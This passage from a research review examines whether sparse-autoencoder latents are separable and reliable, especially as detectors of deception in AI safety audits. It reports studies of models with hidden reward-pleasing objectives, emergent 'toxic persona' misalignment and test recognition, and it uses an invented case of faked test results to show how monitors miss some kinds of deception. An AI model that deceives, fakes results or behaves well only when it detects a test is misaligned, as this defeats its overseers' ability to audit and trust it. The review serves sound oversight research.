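Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, tried to reduce the side effects by changing both the dictionary and the model. They continued training an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with an added penalty on the overlap between decoder directions. They then froze those directions, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model to work with it.

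To test the result, the researchers found twelve latents for male first names and replaced one with another while the model solved arithmetic problems. If a problem was about Mike, the solution should use the new name but reach the same number. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of 3,960 solutions, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. Arithmetic accuracy did not differ significantly. When they replaced the "Mike" latent with one for aquariums in one problem, the model wrote about Aquaman but still got the right answer.

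Other measures of interference improved much less. With the strongest penalty, 77.3% of the original solution's wording survived in order, compared with 76.3% without a penalty. The two weaker penalties gave lower figures than no penalty. The test was also fairly easy, because a character's name has no bearing on the arithmetic. A harder test would change a property that often goes with others, such as a character's profession, and check whether the model also changed the character's gender.

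Miller and colleagues altered the model to suit the dictionary, so their results show that more independent latents are possible, but not that ordinary models already have them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) leaves the model and the SAE unchanged and examines whether the side effects of steering a latent can be predicted from properties such as its decoder direction and how often it is active alongside other latents.

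### What people can recognise in a latent

Human studies have mostly tested whether a latent's examples have something recognisable in common. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), human judges saw five short passages at a time, four that activated the latent and one intruder that did not. They picked out the intruder 65% of the time across 56 latents from a small language model, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy was 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. The judges were the researchers themselves, and each latent had only 10 to 20 trials on average, so a larger study with outside participants could give different figures.

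The intruder passages activated some other latent, so they could differ from the rest in many ways. Someone who mistakes a "red circle" latent for a "red" one will still reject a passage about tax law. High accuracy is therefore evidence that a latent's examples are coherent, but not that the latent represents a single factor.

In a variant judged by a language model, all five passages activated the latent, but one activated it more strongly or more weakly than the others. If each latent only marked the presence of one property, strong and weak examples should look alike. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among strong ones 51% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both all-or-nothing and limited to one meaning. A latent could still follow one property that comes in degrees, but they found no clear sign of this either, since the model found a strong example among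 weak ones no more often than chance.

The largest human study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people to SAE latents from six vision models. Participants saw images that strongly activated a latent, with the relevant areas marked. They then either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the latent to respond or described what the latent represented.

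The median click score, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, was 86 for an older model trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for the four newer general-purpose models. People were most confident about the latents of DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions.

Colin and colleagues also found that latents were easier to understand in models whose representations matched people's broad categories of objects. A finer match with human perception did not predict how understandable the latents were. These correlations are tentative because they come from only six models, but a dictionary can evidently seem understandable to people without reproducing their finer distinctions.

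They also showed how much a result can depend on the wrong answers offered. In an older test, people see images that activate a neuron strongly and others that activate it least, then choose which of two new images activates it. The researchers replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the range, which give little information about what the neuron detects. For one model, people still chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, apparently by ruling out what the neuron did not respond to.

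Methods other than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also produce coherent examples. In an automated test of this kind, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) found that SAE directions scored higher than neurons, but directions from K-means, a simple clustering method, scored higher still. Human studies of individual latents are slow. Participants in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) needed 25 minutes on average for two latents.

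### Dimensions from similarity judgements

The THINGS project offers a human standard that doesn't depend on labels for latents. Its participants see three objects at a time and choose the odd one out. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reports that the collection contains 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. Researchers then fit a list of non-negative numbers to each object, one per dimension, so that the lists predict people's choices.

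If the lists for three objects are xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ, the probability that people choose *k* as the odd one out is

P(k) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, one for animals and one for tools, and the lists are (2, 0) for a cat, (1, 0) for a dog and (0, 2) for a hammer. The dot product is 2 for the cat and dog and 0 for the other two pairs. The predicted probability that people choose the hammer is e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or about 79%.

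*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) obtained 49 dimensions in this way, and later versions have 66 or 68. The dimensions include categories, uses and visual properties. They predict typicality ratings, whereas the overlap between active latents in Bolik and colleagues' experiment did not. Sparse, non-negative dimensions can therefore capture typicality when researchers fit them to human choices and take into account how strongly each dimension applies.

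Even if latents matched the THINGS dimensions, that would not show that the latents are separable. Rotating every object's list of numbers in the same way leaves all the dot products unchanged, so people's choices alone do not determine the axes. Requiring the numbers to be nonnegative rules out many rotations. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a further constraint, an L1 penalty like the one in early SAEs. Latents and THINGS dimensions might therefore match because researchers applied similar penalties to both. People choosing the odd one out can also use several properties at once, and they never have to ignore any.

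*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) fitted dimensions to the choices of people and of a vision network, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. The network's 70 dimensions come from its similarities between images and are not SAE latents. A search of arXiv found no direct comparison between SAE latents and the THINGS dimensions.

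### A Garner test for latents

Such a search also turns up no Garner-style test on latents, although one may exist elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues' sentences are the closest to suitable materials for one, since researchers could use them to measure how a tense latent's activation changes when only sentiment changes. The published score summarises how much each latent reveals about each concept, so it can miss a small effect of sentiment on a latent that mainly follows tense.

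Mueller and colleagues chose concepts that are easy to name and combine, but they also did not measure whether people can judge one concept while ignoring the others. We can infer from their results that some latents follow a single chosen factor in simple sentences. That people can separate this factor from the others is still an assumption, though a plausible one for tense and subject area.

The adjective experiment likewise supports only a conclusion about sets of latents, namely that a noun does not activate a fixed list of properties to which an adjective simply adds more. Researchers would need a filtering test to infer that a particular latent mixes object and colour. To attribute that mixing to the dictionary, they would also need evidence about the model like that which Makelov and colleagues had for names.

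One experiment could test both people and latents. Participants would sort short sentences by tense, first with sentiment held constant and then with sentiment varying, while researchers recorded the latents' activations on the same sentences. If people sorted equally well in both conditions but a tense latent's activation still depended on sentiment, that would be direct evidence that the latent mixes dimensions people can separate. The human result would still need some caution, because Soto and colleagues take passing all their checks on such data to mean only that a dimension *might* be separable.

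## What a feature label can be trusted for in safety work

A latent that mixes tense with sentiment is a problem mostly for researchers. The stakes are higher when the latent is labeled "deception" and an auditor has to decide whether a model is honest. The auditor might conclude that the model is deceiving someone when the latent is active and that it isn't when the latent is inactive, but both conclusions depend on assumptions that the label alone doesn't establish.

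| Premise | Test |
|---|---|
| The label fits the latent's strongest examples | Use the label to predict which new passages activate the latent strongly |
| The latent is active on most cases of deception | Collect deceptive cases without using the latent, then count how many activate it |
| It is active on little else | Sample from everything that activates it, then count how much is deceptive |
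| It ignores irrelevant variation | Vary deception and other factors independently, as in the filtering test |
| The model uses it | Change the latent's activation and compare the effect on behaviour with that of changing other latents |

The share of deceptive cases that activate the latent is its recall. The share of active cases that are deceptive is its precision.

To test a latent labelled as deception, researchers most need to vary the topic of the conversation independently of whether the model is lying. If a user asks for a summary of a novel about a con artist, the latent may be active because the text is about deception, even though the model is summarising it honestly. Researchers therefore need transcripts in which the model lies and others in which it tells the truth, with some of each about deception and some about other topics. They also need transcripts of honest mistakes,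 such as the model repeating a falsehood it learned as fact, because a latent that tracked false statements would respond to both mistakes and lies.

### How scoring can miss silent cases

A label's score reflects how well a language model can use it to tell passages that activate the latent from passages that don't, so the score depends heavily on how researchers choose the passages. Suppose 1 passage in 1,000 is deceptive, and a latent is active on 60% of deceptive passages and on nothing else. A test might use 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. All of the first 50 will be deceptive. Of the passages that don't activate the latent, only about 1 in 2,500 is deceptive, so the second 50 will almost certainly contain none. The label "deceptive" gets a perfect score, although the latent misses 40% of deceptive passages.

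The reliable way to find deceptive passages that a latent misses is to start from the concept and collect deceptive passages without relying on the latent. Sampling active passages of all strengths, instead of only the strongest, doesn't help because the latent doesn't activate at all on the passages it misses. The harder test described at the start, in which the inactive passages activate a latent with a similar direction, is more likely to include them. If a narrower latent has absorbed part of the concept, its direction contains some of the general latent's direction. But the overlap can be small, as it was for the "short" latent, so the narrower latent may not be among the neighbours that researchers sample.

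Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, point out that averaging scores over a dictionary's latents gives little weight to a few that are hard to interpret but active very often. Suppose 990 latents are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have a label score of 0.9, while ten are each active on 30% and have a score of 0.5. The average score is about 0.90. Weighting each latent by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.60, which better reflects the quality of the labels someone will see when inspecting a transcript.

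Labels can be imprecise even for the simplest latents. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for latents that respond almost entirely to one word. In GPT-2 Small, only 64% of the labels for these latents contained the word. Some of the other labels may still be accurate, but an auditor who searched the labels for the word would miss those latents.

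### A latent that misses one kind of deception

The following figures are invented. An auditor has 100,000 transcripts and knows which 1,000 are deceptive. A latent labelled "deception" is active on 600 of the deceptive transcripts and on 600 of the 99,000 honest ones.

| Kind of deception | Transcripts | "Deception" latent active | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about facts | 500 | 400 | 80% |
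| Concealed mistakes | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| Faked test results in software work | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

A narrower latent, labelled "test output", is active on 190 of the 200 transcripts with faked results. It has absorbed the deception content of those cases, as the robin latent absorbed "bird". The "deception" latent's strongest examples are all deceptive, and its label would probably score well. Nothing about that latent itself shows that it misses a whole category of deception.

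By the overall figures, a silent latent is mildly reassuring. Of the 98,800 transcripts on which it is silent, 400 are deceptive, so the chance of deception falls from 1% to about 0.4%. But if the auditor is checking a coding agent whose only opportunity to deceive is to fake test results, the chance stays at about 1% even when the latent is silent. The 60% recall is an average over one mixture of cases and doesn't carry over to a different mixture.

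Adding the narrower latent to the alarm would raise recall to 79%, but a latent for test output is probably also active on honest reports. If it is active on 5,000 honest reports that don't already activate the first latent, precision drops from 50% to about 12%. The auditor could instead sum all latents' contributions along a "deception" direction, which would count the absorbed content but not honest test reports. Finding that direction takes labelled examples of deception, and anyone who has those can train a probe directly on the model's activations.

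### Comparisons with simple probes

In 2025, Smith and colleagues tested whether probes limited to a few SAE latents could compete with probes that read the whole activation at detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected the SAE probes to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

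The researchers' examples came close to varying harmful wording and harmful intent independently. Some prompts combined a harmful request with a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model comply. Others contained the words of a harmful request but asked the model only to count them or to ignore the request. The researchers trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 that included new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

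Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. No single latent could fit the training examples, but about 20 together could. These also worked on similar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the dictionary had lost information relevant to intent.

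Smith and colleagues leave open why this happened. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe succeeds by combining many concepts, or it may have one that the SAE failed to learn. Either way, a latent labelled "harmful request" would have been a poor detector here.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) summarises two larger comparisons that had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on latents did not outperform classifiers trained on the model's activations, even when examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four other methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning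 were also better than latents at making a model write about a concept.

These comparisons may be unfair to SAEs. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's write-up of their results, notes that they used the same layer for every task. A model may represent a concept with a few directions at one layer and many at another. A badly chosen layer would then hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than one that can use the whole activation.

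Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, makes the more basic objection that even if a dictionary broke activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier built on it might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thinks DeepMind tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right ones.

Another participant in the same discussion suggested that a latent might follow the model's own concept, which nearly matches the human one. If the correlation between the two were 0.98, the latent would do worse on a human-labelled test but might predict the model's behaviour better. The proposed test was to use the latent to predict whether the model would refuse a request. This suggestion implies that researchers should judge latents against the model's behaviour as well as against human labels.

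### Whether the model uses what the latent tracks

A latent can predict a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't use it. Suppose two latents always have equal activations, and the model's score for an answer is twice the activation of the second. Both latents predict the score perfectly, but the score falls to zero if the second is set to zero and doesn't change if only the first is. No number of ordinary prompts would show which latent the model uses, because the two activations are always equal.

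Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this result. Data on how activations vary with behaviour do not, in general, determine even the direction of an intervention's effect. Researchers who have access to the model can use its gradient, which measures how much the output changes with each small change in the activations. If Δ is the planned change to the activations and F is the output, then

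estimated effect = the average over prompts of Δ · (gradient of F)

In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A method based on activations selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Removing the top-ranked one barely changed the probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 91% to 97% of the latents whose removal had any effect. A linear probe was right for only 17% to 35%, which is worse than a coin toss, perhaps partly because it used only the final token and so predicted no change for latents active only on earlier ones.

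The gradient estimates the effect of a small change, so researchers still need to carry out the intervention. Cho and colleagues did this for latents tied to single words, where the expected effect is clear. They grouped the results by layer for seven combinations of model and SAE. Deleting these latents significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 cases, so latents of this kind generally contribute to the model's output.

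Individual effects were often small, though. Deleting a latent changed the score by more than 0.1 for 58% of number and digit latents, but for only 13% of ordinary-noun latents. The results also depended on who had trained the dictionary. In the LlamaScope dictionaries, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions 96% to 98% of the time, so other parts of the model seem to have compensated for the deletion. Gemma Scope latents were harder to replace. Cho and colleagues conclude that researchers should not assume a latent's causal role carries over from one family of SAEs to another. Deception is much less well defined than a word, so the causal role of a latent labelled "deception" is unlikely to be more stable.

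Deleting any active latent may disturb the output, so an intervention also needs a comparison. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) compares each candidate with latents that are active about equally often. It counts a latent as causal only if the effect is large, exceeds those of the matched latents and is specific to the target concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures specificity as the drop in the target divided by the average change in everything else. If deleting a "deception" latent reduced both lies and correct arithmetic answers by 20%, the ratio would be 1, and the latent would have no special connection with lying.

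### Latents in safety audits

The best-known safety uses of SAEs relied on further checks. In March 2025, Anthropic published an audit of a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. The objective was to do whatever the model believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it.

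The successful teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and used SAEs alongside searches of the data and tests of the model's behaviour. An active latent gave them a lead, which they could check against training documents and the model's answers to new prompts. Anthropic could confirm their conclusion because it had created the objective. Marks, who worked on the audit, later acknowledged that semantic search (searching text by meaning) was a good alternative for this task, so the audit is stronger evidence that latents can help investigators than that investigators need them.

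In work on "persona features" published in June 2025, OpenAI researchers studied models fine-tuned to give wrong answers in a narrow area, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. These models also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers compared latent activations before and after fine-tuning and found one latent that had become much more active. Quotations from morally dubious characters activated it most strongly, and the researchers called it a "toxic persona" latent.

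They then strengthened the latent in the original model, which produced malicious answers, and weakened it in the fine-tuned models, which made such answers less common. Its activation also helped distinguish misaligned models from others. These results are good evidence for the last premise in the table, that the model uses what the latent tracks. The examples that activate the latent most strongly also suggest a limit on its use as a warning of misalignment, because it could well be active when a user asks the model to write dialogue for a villain.

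Anthropic has used latents in the system cards it publishes with new models, mainly to study evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found that latents related to fake or suspicious content became more active on its alignment tests during training. When researchers suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good behaviour in tests seemed to depend partly on recognising them as tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, named this work as an influence.

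According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.6 used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. They also used a newer method, natural language autoencoders, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude recognised a test without mentioning it. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, these fluent descriptions need checking at least as much as two-word labels do, and the researchers checked their findings using other methods.

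### Discovering concepts and detecting them

All of these audits used latents to suggest something that investigators had not specified in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for this kind of discovery, such as finding which concepts in a news headline predict how many people will click on it. Other methods work well for detection and steering, where the concept is already known.

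Peng, Movva and colleagues give two reasons why SAEs are more useful for discovery than for detection. In detection, latents start at a disadvantage because a reconstruction can't contain more information about an input than the original activation. In discovery, SAEs supply a list of candidates that is both varied and short enough to search. They describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model wrote a rhyming couplet. A unit for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written the second line, which ended in that word. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point. The unit also had to be specific, because one that responded to all animals would not have shown that the model was planning a particular rhyme. Interventions then supported the conclusion that it was.

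An unreliable latent does less damage in discovery than in detection, because researchers can set it aside once they have a hypothesis. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that surprising headlines get more clicks, they can mark which headlines are surprising and test the hypothesis without the latent. In detection, the result depends on the latent itself, so every time it fails to fire on an example of the concept, that example is missed.

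The DeepMind researchers largely accept that discovery is the more promising use, but they point out that this claim is weaker than the field's early hopes, which included a complete decomposition into clearly represented concepts. Nanda was unsure whether discovery alone should be the main focus of interpretability. He argued that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap between latents and probes on that task counts against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that simpler methods could match SAEs on some discovery tasks, such as spotting misleading patterns in a dataset.

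Marks thinks that discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value, and sees more value in known problems for which nobody can collect the right examples. For example, a model might give the answer it computes to be true, or the answer it predicts a human would believe. If the two agree in every case that people can check, a probe trained on labelled data cannot tell them apart, but a person who could recognise the relevant latents might.

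Marks and colleagues had tried something similar on a model that guessed people's professions from short biographies. They removed latents related to gender, without using labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that this is a reason to be less confident in the method on harder problems. Another participant doubted that such labelled data would often be unavailable, since anyone willing to put so much effort into interpretability could probably create it.

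This use depends more than any other on separable latents. If the latents for gender had also carried information about profession, removing them would have damaged the classifier. A person choosing latents by their labels would need a filtering test to detect this overlap, but filtering tests require examples in which the factors vary independently, which are missing here. Researchers might build such examples artificially or test the latents on simpler text, but the latents may behave differently on the real task.

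### What laboratories say now

In 2025, Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs but kept them as one tool among others. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were still useful for debugging mysterious failures. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, described a broader shift across the team's research, from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on them.

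Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. That goal is now less central, and the team gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring activations and investigating the causes of misbehaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more necessary to look inside them. Lindsey cites this ability in Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

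SAEs remain part of safety work. In June 2026, Anthropic described its usual procedure, in which researchers find transcripts with worrying behaviour, identify latents active in them, and use those latents as probes on other transcripts or to trace how the behaviour arose. This is difficult in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, and many latents respond to syntax or particular words.

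One experiment reduced this load by averaging the activations over each turn of a conversation before training the SAE. When a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, the ordinary latents mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, but the most active latent in the new SAE related to wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the new latents as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, the new latents were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for the ordinary ones. Averaging may therefore help an investigator find a general pattern but lose details needed to locate where it occurs.

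Some researchers now question whether they need a dictionary at all. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers have misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study most neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in safety tasks, choosing them by the examples that activated them most strongly, their automated descriptions and their effects on the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. SAEs have a similar record, so the limits on detection may come more from choosing units by their descriptions than from using sparse dictionaries.

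### Leads, alarms and assurances

How much an auditor should trust a label depends on what they do after seeing that the latent is active or silent. If they are looking for hypotheses, the label only needs to be right often enough to be worth following up, because the evidence for the final conclusion comes from elsewhere, such as training documents or an intervention. A latent with a recall of 60% can still provide a good lead, and a mistaken label wastes only the time it takes to rule it out. The relevant measure is how many real problems investigators find with latents compared with methods that take less effort, including semantic search.

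An alarm has to work without such an investigation each time, so its recall and precision matter directly. Researchers should measure recall separately for each kind of deception, on examples they collected without using the latent, and measure precision at the rate of deception they expect in use. In the invented example, half the alarms were correct because 1% of transcripts were deceptive. If only 1 in 10,000 is deceptive, a million transcripts will include 100 deceptive ones and produce about 60 correct alarms and 6,060 false ones, a precision of 1%. Filtering tests help explain the false alarms, for instance by showing that fiction about liars causes many of them. An alarm does not need a causal role, just as a rash can be a sign of an infection without causing it. But it should do at least as well as a probe trained on the same labelled examples, and latents mostly did worse in the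 2025 comparisons.

Marks suggests that many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that would rely on a complete and accurate account of a model's computation. Certifying in this way that a model is not deceptive would require a dictionary with latents for every form of deception the model can represent, each active whenever that form occurs. Wider dictionaries keep capturing content that narrower ones left out, and the DeepMind probes detected information about intent that the reconstructions had lost. If a "deception" latent is missing from a list or inactive on a transcript, the reason may therefore be a gap in the dictionary.

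Testing can put an upper limit on the miss rate, but only for the kinds of deception included in the test. If an alarm catches all of 300 independently sampled examples of faked test results, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such cases. Anthropic's hidden-objective audit offers a way to test for unfamiliar cases, in which one group trains models with hidden behaviours and another looks for them without knowing what they are. Even a method that succeeded on all of 20 such models could still miss up to about one in seven, at the same confidence level.
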